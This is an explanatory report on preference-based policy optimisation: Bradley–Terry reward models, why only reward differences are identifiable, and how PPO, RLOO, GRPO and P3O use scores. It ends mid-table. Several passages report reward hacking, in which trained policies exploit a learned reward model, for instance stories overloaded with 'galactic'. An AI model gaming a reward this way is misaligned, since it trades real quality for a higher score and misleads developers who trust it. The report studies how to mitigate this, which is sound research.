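# Relative reward differences and learned scalar rewards in preference-based policy optimisation

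## How comparisons become a training signal

Preference-based policy optimisation methods train language and image models on comparisons, which are judgements by people or other AI models that one response to a prompt is better than another. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Developers use comparisons for tasks where a program can't check whether a response is correct, such as writing a poem.

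People usually find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one or score each one. Annotators often use a multi-point scale to record how much better the preferred response is. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from an RLHF course, that almost everyone then discards this rating and trains on pairs labelled "chosen" and "rejected".

In the usual RLHF recipe, developers fit a model to the comparisons. This model outputs a score for every response, and reinforcement learning pushes the score up, even though the data never contained a score. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a misalignment between the two stages, in which reward models learn relative preferences but the algorithms that use them rely on the size of the reward. Whether training should use the scores, the gaps between them, or only their order depends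 on what comparisons can determine.

### Policy, reference policy and reward model

The model being trained is called the *policy*, written $\pi$. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Training normally starts from a model that has learned to imitate good demonstrations. Developers keep a frozen copy of that starting model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and discourage the policy from drifting too far from it.

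A *reward model* takes a prompt $x$ and one response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. It is usually a modified language model. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that developers add a final linear layer that maps the model's internal representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) to one score.

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a reward-model dataset of about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. When they shuffled these pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs together as one training item prevented the overfitting.

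### From comparisons to scores

The bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rate sports teams from match results. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

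Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and its input is the *reward difference*, the score of $y_1$ minus the score of the other response. That difference is the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks $y_1$.

For example, a reward model might give four responses to the same prompt, A, B, C and D, scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and −0.5. The gap between A and B is 0.1, and $\sigma(0.1) = 0.525$, so a judge should prefer A to B about 52.5% of the time. The gap between A and D is 1.7, and $\sigma(1.7) = 0.846$, so a judge should prefer A to D about 85% of the time. By these scores, A, B and C are close to interchangeable, and D is clearly worse.

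Those percentages are fairly close to those in real annotation. Two labellers judging independently should agree on A and D about 74% of the time (both pick A, or both pick D), and on A and B 50% of the time. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a typical comparison in that project was more like A against D than A against B, though the average surely covers a mixture of the two.

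*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic function. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator sees that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is an equally reasonable model due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

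Choosing between the logistic and normal assumptions does not affect the order of responses, but it changes the reward gaps between them. An 84.6% preference means a gap of 1.7 under the logistic assumption and about 1.02 under the normal one. Most of that difference is a change of units, but not all of it, because moving from 84.6% to 99.9% multiplies the logistic gap by about four and the normal gap by about three. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on an assumption about noise that nobody ordinarily checks during training.

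Reward modelling also uses very few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of rival chatbots. On that site, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared with just one other, so $N$ responses yield only $N/2$ comparisons, far too few to estimate each score separately. The method can work only because the reward model is a function of the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to other responses with similar features.

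For rankings of more than two responses there is an extension, the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. If $\tau(k)$ is the response in place $k$ among $K$ responses, then

$$P(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{\tau(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_{\tau(j)})}}.$$

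With $K = 2$, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. For the four example responses, the ranking A, B, C, D has probability $0.344 \times 0.475 \times 0.818 \approx 0.134$. So even if the scores are exactly right, judges would produce the correct order only about one time in seven or eight, compared with one time in 24 if they ranked at random.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed verdicts become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, the standard loss is

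$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If an annotator prefers A to D, as expected, the loss on that pair is 0.168. If the annotator prefers D, the loss is 1.868, and the resulting update to the gap is more than five times as strong. Each label for A widens the gap a little, and only labels the other way, on this pair or similar ones, stop it from growing. This is how binary labels produce gaps of different sizes. These sizes carry information beyond a ranking, but they come from the balance of agreement and disagreement across many loosely similar pairs, interpreted under the logistic assumption.

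### What the loss leaves undetermined

Suppose we add a constant to every score for a given prompt, and allow the constant to differ from prompt to prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

For any two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + c(x) - r(x,y_l) - c(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels. Scores of 11.2, 11.1, 11.0 and 9.5 for A, B, C and D therefore fit the data as well as the original four. The same holds for Plackett–Luce, where a factor of $e^{c(x)}$ cancels from every fraction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions *equivalent* if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot distinguish equivalent functions, however many are collected.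 Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, say that only reward differences are identifiable from pairs.

Because the reward model's training loss depends only on differences between rewards, the InstructGPT researchers shifted the model before starting reinforcement learning so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average. This shift adds the same constant to every reward, so it doesn't remove the separate offset that training happened to produce for each prompt.

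The offset in a prompt's rewards cannot change which of several responses to that prompt scores highest, but it matters when responses are pooled across prompts, for instance to select the best 30% of a dataset. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this by training reward models on human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The models were identical except that one version's loss included a term for matching each prompt's average rating, while the other's left the offset free, as Bradley–Terry training does. On 1,123 held-out prompts, the larger of the two model sizes tested ordered responses within a prompt slightly better without the term (76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts had ratings 0.118 points lower. Comparisons within a prompt give no information about the offset, whereas ordinary regression on ratings does, because an error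 in a prompt's average adds to the loss.

Only adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Doubling all four scores in the example would raise the predicted probability that judges prefer A to D from 0.846 to 0.968, a change that could be tested against the data.

### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the standard aim is a policy that earns high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

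$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, weighted by $\beta > 0$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The penalty guards against *over-optimisation*, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. This can happen because the reward model was trained only on the kind of responses the starting model writes, so its scores for other responses are unreliable.

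This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. For a fixed prompt, write the KL term out and divide everything by $-\beta$. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

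$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi^{*} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta - \log Z$, and substituting this turns the quantity to minimise into

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

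Since only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^{*}$, the optimal policy is $\pi^{*}$. This is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because the sum runs over every possible response. But it disappears from any comparison of two responses to the same prompt:

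$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

The optimum depends only on reward differences, because adding $c(x)$ to every score multiplies both $Z(x)$ and the numerator by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ and leaves $\pi^{*}$ unchanged. The level of the scores, which comparisons cannot determine, therefore should not matter, but it can in practice because real algorithms only approximate the optimum. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out that PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, can reach different results from two equivalent reward models.

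The sizes of the gaps between scores affect even the exact optimum. Suppose A, B, C and D are the only possible responses and the reference policy makes them equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives them 34%, 31%, 28% and 6%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the shares are 67%, 24%, 9% and almost nothing. Spacing the scores evenly between 1.2 and −0.5 keeps the same ranking but changes the optimal shares at $\beta = 1$ to 48%, 27%, 16% and 9%.

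Sun and colleagues argue that order is nonetheless enough, because a reward model's purpose is to identify good responses and any order-preserving transformation of the reward will still do that. This holds for picking the best response from a batch, but not for the KL-penalised objective, where discarding the gaps between rewards changes the optimal policy. Whether that is a loss depends on how reliable the gaps are, and the argument so far gives reasons for some doubt.

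### Three places where a single number can enter

Arguments about "scalar" and "relative" rewards often go wrong because a single number per response can enter training at three separate places.

Feedback models differ in their output. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort them by the form of that output (a bare number, a written critique with a number, or a critique from which software extracts the number) and by whether they score each response individually or select the best candidate. These choices are largely independent, so a model that writes critiques may still score each response individually. A *pairwise judge* reads two responses together and picks the better one without scoring either alone. Its verdict can be a number, as the reward model survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes, but that number describes how the two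 responses compare.

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from pairs of responses but scores one response at a time in use, as *PaTaRM* (2025) explains in its comparison of reward-model types. Scoring responses individually also takes fewer model calls than judging every pair. For eight responses, it takes eight calls rather than 28. *RewardAnything* (2025) instead proposes a model that reads the whole list and scores every response in one call.

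The optimiser may also receive a number for each response. This may be the raw score, a value computed from the scores of several responses, or a figure built from a judge's verdicts, such as the *group win rate*, the share of the other sampled responses that a response beats. Repeated pairwise verdicts can also build a ranking (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025). The literature has no settled name for the step where comparisons become one number per response for the optimiser, so this report uses the term "scalar boundary".

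Finally, the loss that trains the policy can use either reward levels or reward differences. GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, is a borderline case. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average is equivalent to averaging the differences between a response's reward and every reward in the group, so the offset $c(x)$ cancels, but each response still gets its own score.

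| Feedback | What the optimiser receives | What the loss works on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score for each response | The score | Levels, less a learned baseline | PPO |
| A score for each response | The score after group normalisation | Differences from the group average | GRPO |
| A score for each response | A value fixed by rank | Order | GOPO |
| A score for each response | The gap between two scores | Differences | P3O, the method of Wu and colleagues |
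| A verdict on each pair | A group win rate | Standing within the group | Training with a pairwise judge |
| Preference pairs, with no feedback model | A label for each pair | Differences between log-probability ratios | DPO |

A model that scores each response can be used for any of the first four rows, because each of them keeps the score or discards part of it. GOPO discards the most. Its reasoning, which *G3PO* (2026) repeats, is that models trained on preferences are better at telling which response is superior than at giving each a specific reward. Going from comparisons to scores is harder, because a pairwise judge cannot supply a level, and even a group win rate is relative to the other responses the policy happened to produce. A loss that works on levels cannot use preference pairs until somebody builds scores from them.

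Some methods combine features from different rows. Wu and colleagues pair the DPO loss, which normally needs no reward model, with a trained reward model and call the result online DPO. Standard DPO has no separate reward model but still uses a scalar reward. It rearranges the formula for $\pi^{*}$ so that the policy's own log-probability ratio, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, serves as the reward, and then fits it with the Bradley–Terry loss. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes IPO as seeking a policy whose responses people would probably prefer to the reference policy's, subject to a penalty for drift.

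The Bradley–Terry assumption places every response to a prompt on a single scale. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong restriction on the structure of preferences. For example, if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

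## The case for optimising a learned reward score

Developers who train on scores accept the restriction to a single scale because a reward model can score every new response the policy generates during training. A labelling project yields only a fixed set of comparisons between existing responses.

Supporters also value reward models for capturing qualities that people recognise but can't spell out. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* for counselling and creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The main alternative there is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each response, but a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues accept that policies learn to exploit reward models, but they argue that the score should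 remain the main measure of quality, with other terms added to protect it.

### Training with PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) normally uses four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a *value network*, which predicts how much reward is still to come. At the start of each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Response A from the running example would score 1.2.

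That score arrives only at the end of the response, but PPO works token by token. It charges the KL penalty at each token and adds the score at the last one. For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward at token $t$ is

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $t$. A token costs reward if the policy makes it more likely than the reference policy does. Added up over a response and averaged over many responses, these costs equal the KL penalty in the objective.

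Next comes the *advantage*, the number that decides how strongly to encourage or discourage each token. In its simplest form it is the reward that actually followed, minus the value network's prediction:

$$A_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} R_s - V(x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose that partway through response A the value network predicts a remaining reward of 0.8, and the rest of the response then receives 1.1 (the score of 1.2 minus 0.1 in KL penalties). The advantage is 0.3, so PPO makes the next token more likely. Most implementations use a refinement called Generalized Advantage Estimation, which also uses the value network's predictions at later tokens. The value network learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

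Subtracting a prediction doesn't change the direction of the update on average. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The baseline changes how noisy the updates are. If responses A, B, C and D scored 11.2, 11.1, 11.0 and 9.5, an update without a baseline would make D more likely every time the policy generated it. The larger increases for A, B and C would outweigh this only over many samples. With a baseline near 10.7, D gets a negative advantage straight away. PPO's value network has to learn that baseline for each prompt, and until it does, a shift in the rewards can disturb the updates.

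The last step changes the policy, usually with one to four gradient steps per batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of each token's new probability to its old one and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it. PPO stops raising that probability once it passes 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.08 if the advantage is negative. As Lambert explains in a textbook on RLHF, clipping removes the gradient only when the probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. If it has moved the wrong way, the token still gets a full correction. The policy then generates new responses and the cycle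 repeats.

### Replacing the value network with a group of samples

The value network is usually another copy of the language model, so it takes a lot of memory, and Lambert notes that researchers have not settled on a good way to train it. There may also be little need for one, because many RLHF methods, as Liu and colleagues point out, treat a whole response as a single action. The network then only has to predict the score of a typical response to each prompt, which can be estimated by scoring several responses from the policy.

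REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) does this. REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, with no clipping. For each of $G$ responses to a prompt, RLOO uses the average reward of the others as the baseline:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

*Back to Basics* (2024), which applied the method to RLHF, likens this baseline to a value function without parameters. The baseline leaves out the response's own reward, so it is independent of that response and the argument above still holds exactly. For A, the baseline is $(1.1 + 1.0 - 0.5)/3 = 0.53$ and the advantage is 0.67.

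Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but computes the advantage from the whole group:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The four example scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.696, which gives these advantages:

| Response | Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
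| B | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.60 | −1.72 |

RLOO and GRPO both apply a response's advantage to all of its tokens. RLOO normally subtracts a response's total KL penalty from its reward before computing the baseline, while GRPO puts the penalty in the loss as a separate term.

The two columns look alike because the formulas are nearly the same. The RLOO advantage equals $\frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$, so with four responses it is 4/3 times the difference between a response's score and the group average. GRPO divides that difference by the standard deviation instead. Multiplying all four scores by ten would therefore make the RLOO advantages ten times larger but leave the GRPO advantages unchanged. GRPO keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a group but discards their absolute size, and it can magnify trivial gaps when the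 scores are nearly tied.

RLOO's update is relative in the same way as GRPO's, although the reward is a score. A's RLOO advantage is the average of its reward differences from B, C and D: $(0.1 + 0.2 + 1.7)/3 = 0.67$. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that GRPO never needs a common reward scale across prompts. Using relative rewards is older than RLHF for chatbots. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes self-critical sequence training, a method for tasks such as translation and image captioning. It multiplied the gradient by the score of a sampled output minus the score of the model's most likely output.

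People who defend learned reward scores are usually defending a feedback model that evaluates one response at a time and an optimiser that accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. They rarely defend absolute reward levels.

Dropping the value network seems to reduce performance only slightly. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with both PPO and GRPO, using four responses per prompt and a reward model of the same size. The average over five benchmarks, mostly mathematics, science and coding, rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with PPO and to 52.0 with GRPO. They found methods without a value network less stable, so they normalised each prompt's rewards and then shrank the negative ones by a constant factor.

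### What a score makes possible

Scoring a response with a reward model takes little compute because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the model needs only a single forward pass and generates no text. In each training step, Baldo and colleagues score 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 prompts. Comparing every pair within those groups would take 3,840 judgements, and many pairwise judges write out their reasoning before each verdict. *IRPM* (2026) gives this overhead as a reason to build judges that score responses individually. The saving is smaller if a judge compares each response with one fixed "anchor" answer, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), because that would take only 512 judgements, one per response.

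**Labels for new responses.** *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO so that the feedback applies to the policy's own responses. It takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, but doesn't train the policy on the dataset's preference labels, because a reward model supplies all the rewards. A pairwise judge can also label new responses, so this is an argument against fixed preference data more than against comparisons.

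A learned reward score can show how much better one response is than another. In the example, the RLOO advantages of B and C differ by 0.13, and those of C and D differ by 2.00, so most of the update goes into avoiding D and very little into separating three responses that judges could hardly tell apart. A plain ranking would treat both gaps as equal. The size of the gaps is useful only if it is reliable, and Chang and colleagues, who train on such scores, warn that a higher score doesn't always mean a better response.

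**Easy combination with other rewards.** Developers often want to discourage something specific, such as excessive length. With a score they can just subtract. Baldo and colleagues use

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows unwanted behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda = 0.5$. Under the Bradley–Terry model this weight has a meaning. A response that would otherwise tie with a rival now counts as if judges would prefer it only 38% of the time. If A broke one rule, its score would fall from 1.2 to 0.7, below B and C but still above D. Its distance from the group average would shrink from 0.5 to 0.125, so training would still encourage it, but much less.

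Subtracting a penalty from the reward requires a number for each response, but that number need not come from a scalar reward model. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes subtracting a length penalty from a reward computed from pairwise verdicts.

Some adjustments make the reward level matter again. The length penalty of Chang and colleagues lowers an overlong response's score only if that score is positive, so whether the penalty applies can depend on a prompt's arbitrary offset. The shrinking step of Hou and colleagues avoids this problem because it comes after normalisation, when a negative score means the response is below its group's average.

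A reward model trained for reinforcement learning can also be used to pick the best of $N$ responses, either to show to a user or to serve as a training example. Hou and colleagues tested best-of-$N$ selection with their reward models on four reasoning benchmarks. It improved results considerably more than PPO training with $N$ responses per prompt did, so the reward models could identify better answers than the trained policy produced.

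Scores are a less reliable guide to choosing data. Chang and colleagues scored the chosen and rejected responses in three public datasets and found the widest average gap in HelpSteer3, at 6.65 points, compared with 4.98 for Arena Human Preference and 4.18 for HH-RLHF. Yet when they trained on HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They eventually chose HH-RLHF, which had the narrowest gap, and filtered out defective examples.

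### Published recipes that use scalar reward models

InstructGPT's developers ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts in 2022 and initialised the value network from the reward model. By 2025, developers were doing much of their reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, was trained with preference reward models only in the final stage, alongside automatic checks. Scalar reward models remain in use for open-ended tasks, and three recent papers describe how they are used.

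*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a Bradley–Terry reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 82,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher, accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion. The small models' scores also depended more on style than on overall quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that scalar models beat generative ones (models that write out a judgement) at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but improve only marginally up to 70 billion, while generative models improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The two papers use different benchmarks, and whether a gain looks marginal depends partly on how it is presented, since going from 92.0% to 95.2% removes about 40% of the errors.

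NVIDIA's researchers also found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse. They therefore took their prompts from the reward model's dataset and left out mathematics prompts, which had lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 2% in early experiments. Chang and colleagues likewise found their reward model unreliable on complex instructions and on tasks for AI agents, and excluded both.

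NVIDIA does this training first, because it makes responses less wordy and repetitive, which helps the later training on reasoning. Amazon does it last, to limit how long the policy can exploit a flawed reward. Amazon's stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts for which a language model judges the responses, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks that the team monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. The creative writing result was still below the 60.3% of the official model, which Zhipu AI, the original developer, had trained from the same base.

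| Source | Reward model | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 72 billion parameters, Bradley–Terry | GRPO with full group normalisation and no KL penalty; an extra penalty for mixing languages |
| Chang and colleagues | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | GRPO on the raw score with a linear length penalty |
| Baldo and colleagues | Bradley–Terry models for counselling and for stories | Minus 0.5 for each unwanted behaviour, then minus the group average, with no division by the standard deviation |

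NVIDIA's version is especially simple because it makes only one update per batch. The probability ratio is therefore always 1 and clipping never applies, which reduces the method to REINFORCE with group-normalised scores.

Experiments by Baldo and colleagues show why the extra terms matter. When they trained on the reward model alone for 200 steps, its score kept rising, but quality on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. On a creative-writing benchmark it peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8, by which time almost every story contained the word "galactic". In their alternative, a second language model checked recent responses every five steps for habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote penalties against them. With these penalties, the final benchmark results were 3.80 and 60.5, both above the peaks reached without them. This supports keeping a learned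 score as the main reward, but also suggests that it is not safe to optimise for long by itself.

Other developers have moved away from scalar reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping them for tasks that are hard to check. The policy acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also from NVIDIA, describes a generative model that reads two responses, reasons about both, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them. NVIDIA says such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), published about three months after the first *Nemotron-Cascade*, adopts a judge of this kind and compares every pair of responses to a prompt, despite the extra computation.

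The *Beam Model Technical Report* provides the most direct evidence against individual scores. It tested several rewards within GRPO, all from a generative reward model. The individual scores within each group of responses spanned only about a quarter of the available range, and verdicts from comparisons with an anchor answer worked better. Replacing the plain verdict with the strength of the reward model's preference gave nearly the maximum reward for slight or non-existent improvements.

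## The case for optimising differences between scores

PPO is trained on absolute scores, but comparisons cannot determine the overall level of those scores. Its value network has to learn this level so that it can be subtracted. Some researchers therefore keep the reward model but pass only the difference between two scores to the loss. P3O uses that difference to weight a policy gradient, and a later method, REBEL, uses it as a regression target.

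### A policy gradient built from pairs

Wu and colleagues derive P3O (Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization) from the ordinary policy gradient. For a single prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\sum_{y} r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y).$$

Subtracting a baseline changes nothing on average, so we can subtract the policy's own expected reward:

$$\sum_{y_1} r(y_1)\,\nabla \pi(y_1) \;-\; \sum_{y_1,\,y_2} r(y_2)\,\pi(y_2)\,\nabla \pi(y_1).$$

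The probabilities $\pi(y_2)$ add up to one, so multiplying the first sum by them leaves it unchanged and lets the two sums combine:

$$\sum_{y_1,\,y_2} \big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\,\pi(y_2)\,\nabla \pi(y_1).$$

Only the reward difference is left. Swapping the labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ and averaging the two versions gives a formula that treats both responses alike. For pairs sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy at the start of the round, it is

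$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_2 \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\,\rho_1 \rho_2\,\nabla \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}.$$

The ratios $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ correct for changes in the policy since it generated the responses. If the policy samples A and D from the running example, the update raises the odds of A relative to D with a weight of 1.7. The weight is 0.1 for A and B. P3O treats each response as a single action and needs no value network.

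On the first gradient step both ratios equal 1, so the formula is exactly RLOO with two responses. P3O differs only in how it handles later steps on the same responses. Wu and colleagues tried clipping each response's ratio separately, much as PPO does. They also tried clipping the two jointly, which stops the update once the log-odds between the responses have moved by a fixed amount. Joint clipping gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so they used it for their main comparisons.

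### When equivalent rewards produce different updates

Wu and colleagues call an algorithm *invariant* if two equivalent reward functions always lead to the same update on the same prompts and responses. They prove that P3O is invariant, because the offset $c(x)$ cancels, and that PPO is not. The simplest case for PPO is a one-token response, whose advantage is $r(x,y) - V(x)$. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward adds $c(x)$ to the advantage, unless the value network's prediction rises by the same amount.

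In longer responses, earlier tokens receive less of the extra constant, because Generalized Advantage Estimation shrinks it by a factor of $\lambda$ with each token of distance from the end. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 50 places before the end receives about 8% of it. The constant therefore doesn't average out as an ordinary baseline would. If it is positive, a token that ends the response gets a larger bonus than one that continues it, so the policy learns to stop early for reasons unrelated to quality.

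The theorem assumes that the value network starts out the same under both rewards and stays fixed. Once the network's predictions have also shifted by $c(x)$, every advantage is the same as it was without the offset. So the theorem shows that an arbitrary offset can distort PPO's updates while the value network is learning, but not that PPO ends up with a worse policy. The distortion comes from the learned value network rather than from scalar rewards, so it doesn't affect RLOO or GRPO, which have no value network.

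### How P3O performed

Wu and colleagues tested P3O on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, and on questions from HH-RLHF. The policies had 6 billion parameters for TL;DR and 1 or 6 billion for HH-RLHF. The researchers tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for the other methods. They also doubled PPO's batch size so that every method used the same number of responses.

On TL;DR, P3O reached almost the highest reward of any method while staying closer to the starting model. Online DPO, which used the same reward model, learned faster, but its KL divergence was about 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward. On HH-RLHF, P3O achieved higher reward than PPO at a given KL divergence for both policy sizes.

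The researchers then took the highest-reward checkpoint of each 6-billion-parameter HH-RLHF run and asked GPT-4 which answers were more helpful. GPT-4 preferred P3O to PPO 57.0% of the time and to the starting model 69.3% of the time. The reward model scored online DPO's answer higher than P3O's in 49.5% of comparisons, but GPT-4 preferred it in only 45.4%.

| Method | Average reward | KL divergence | Average length (tokens) |
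|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.83 | 80 |
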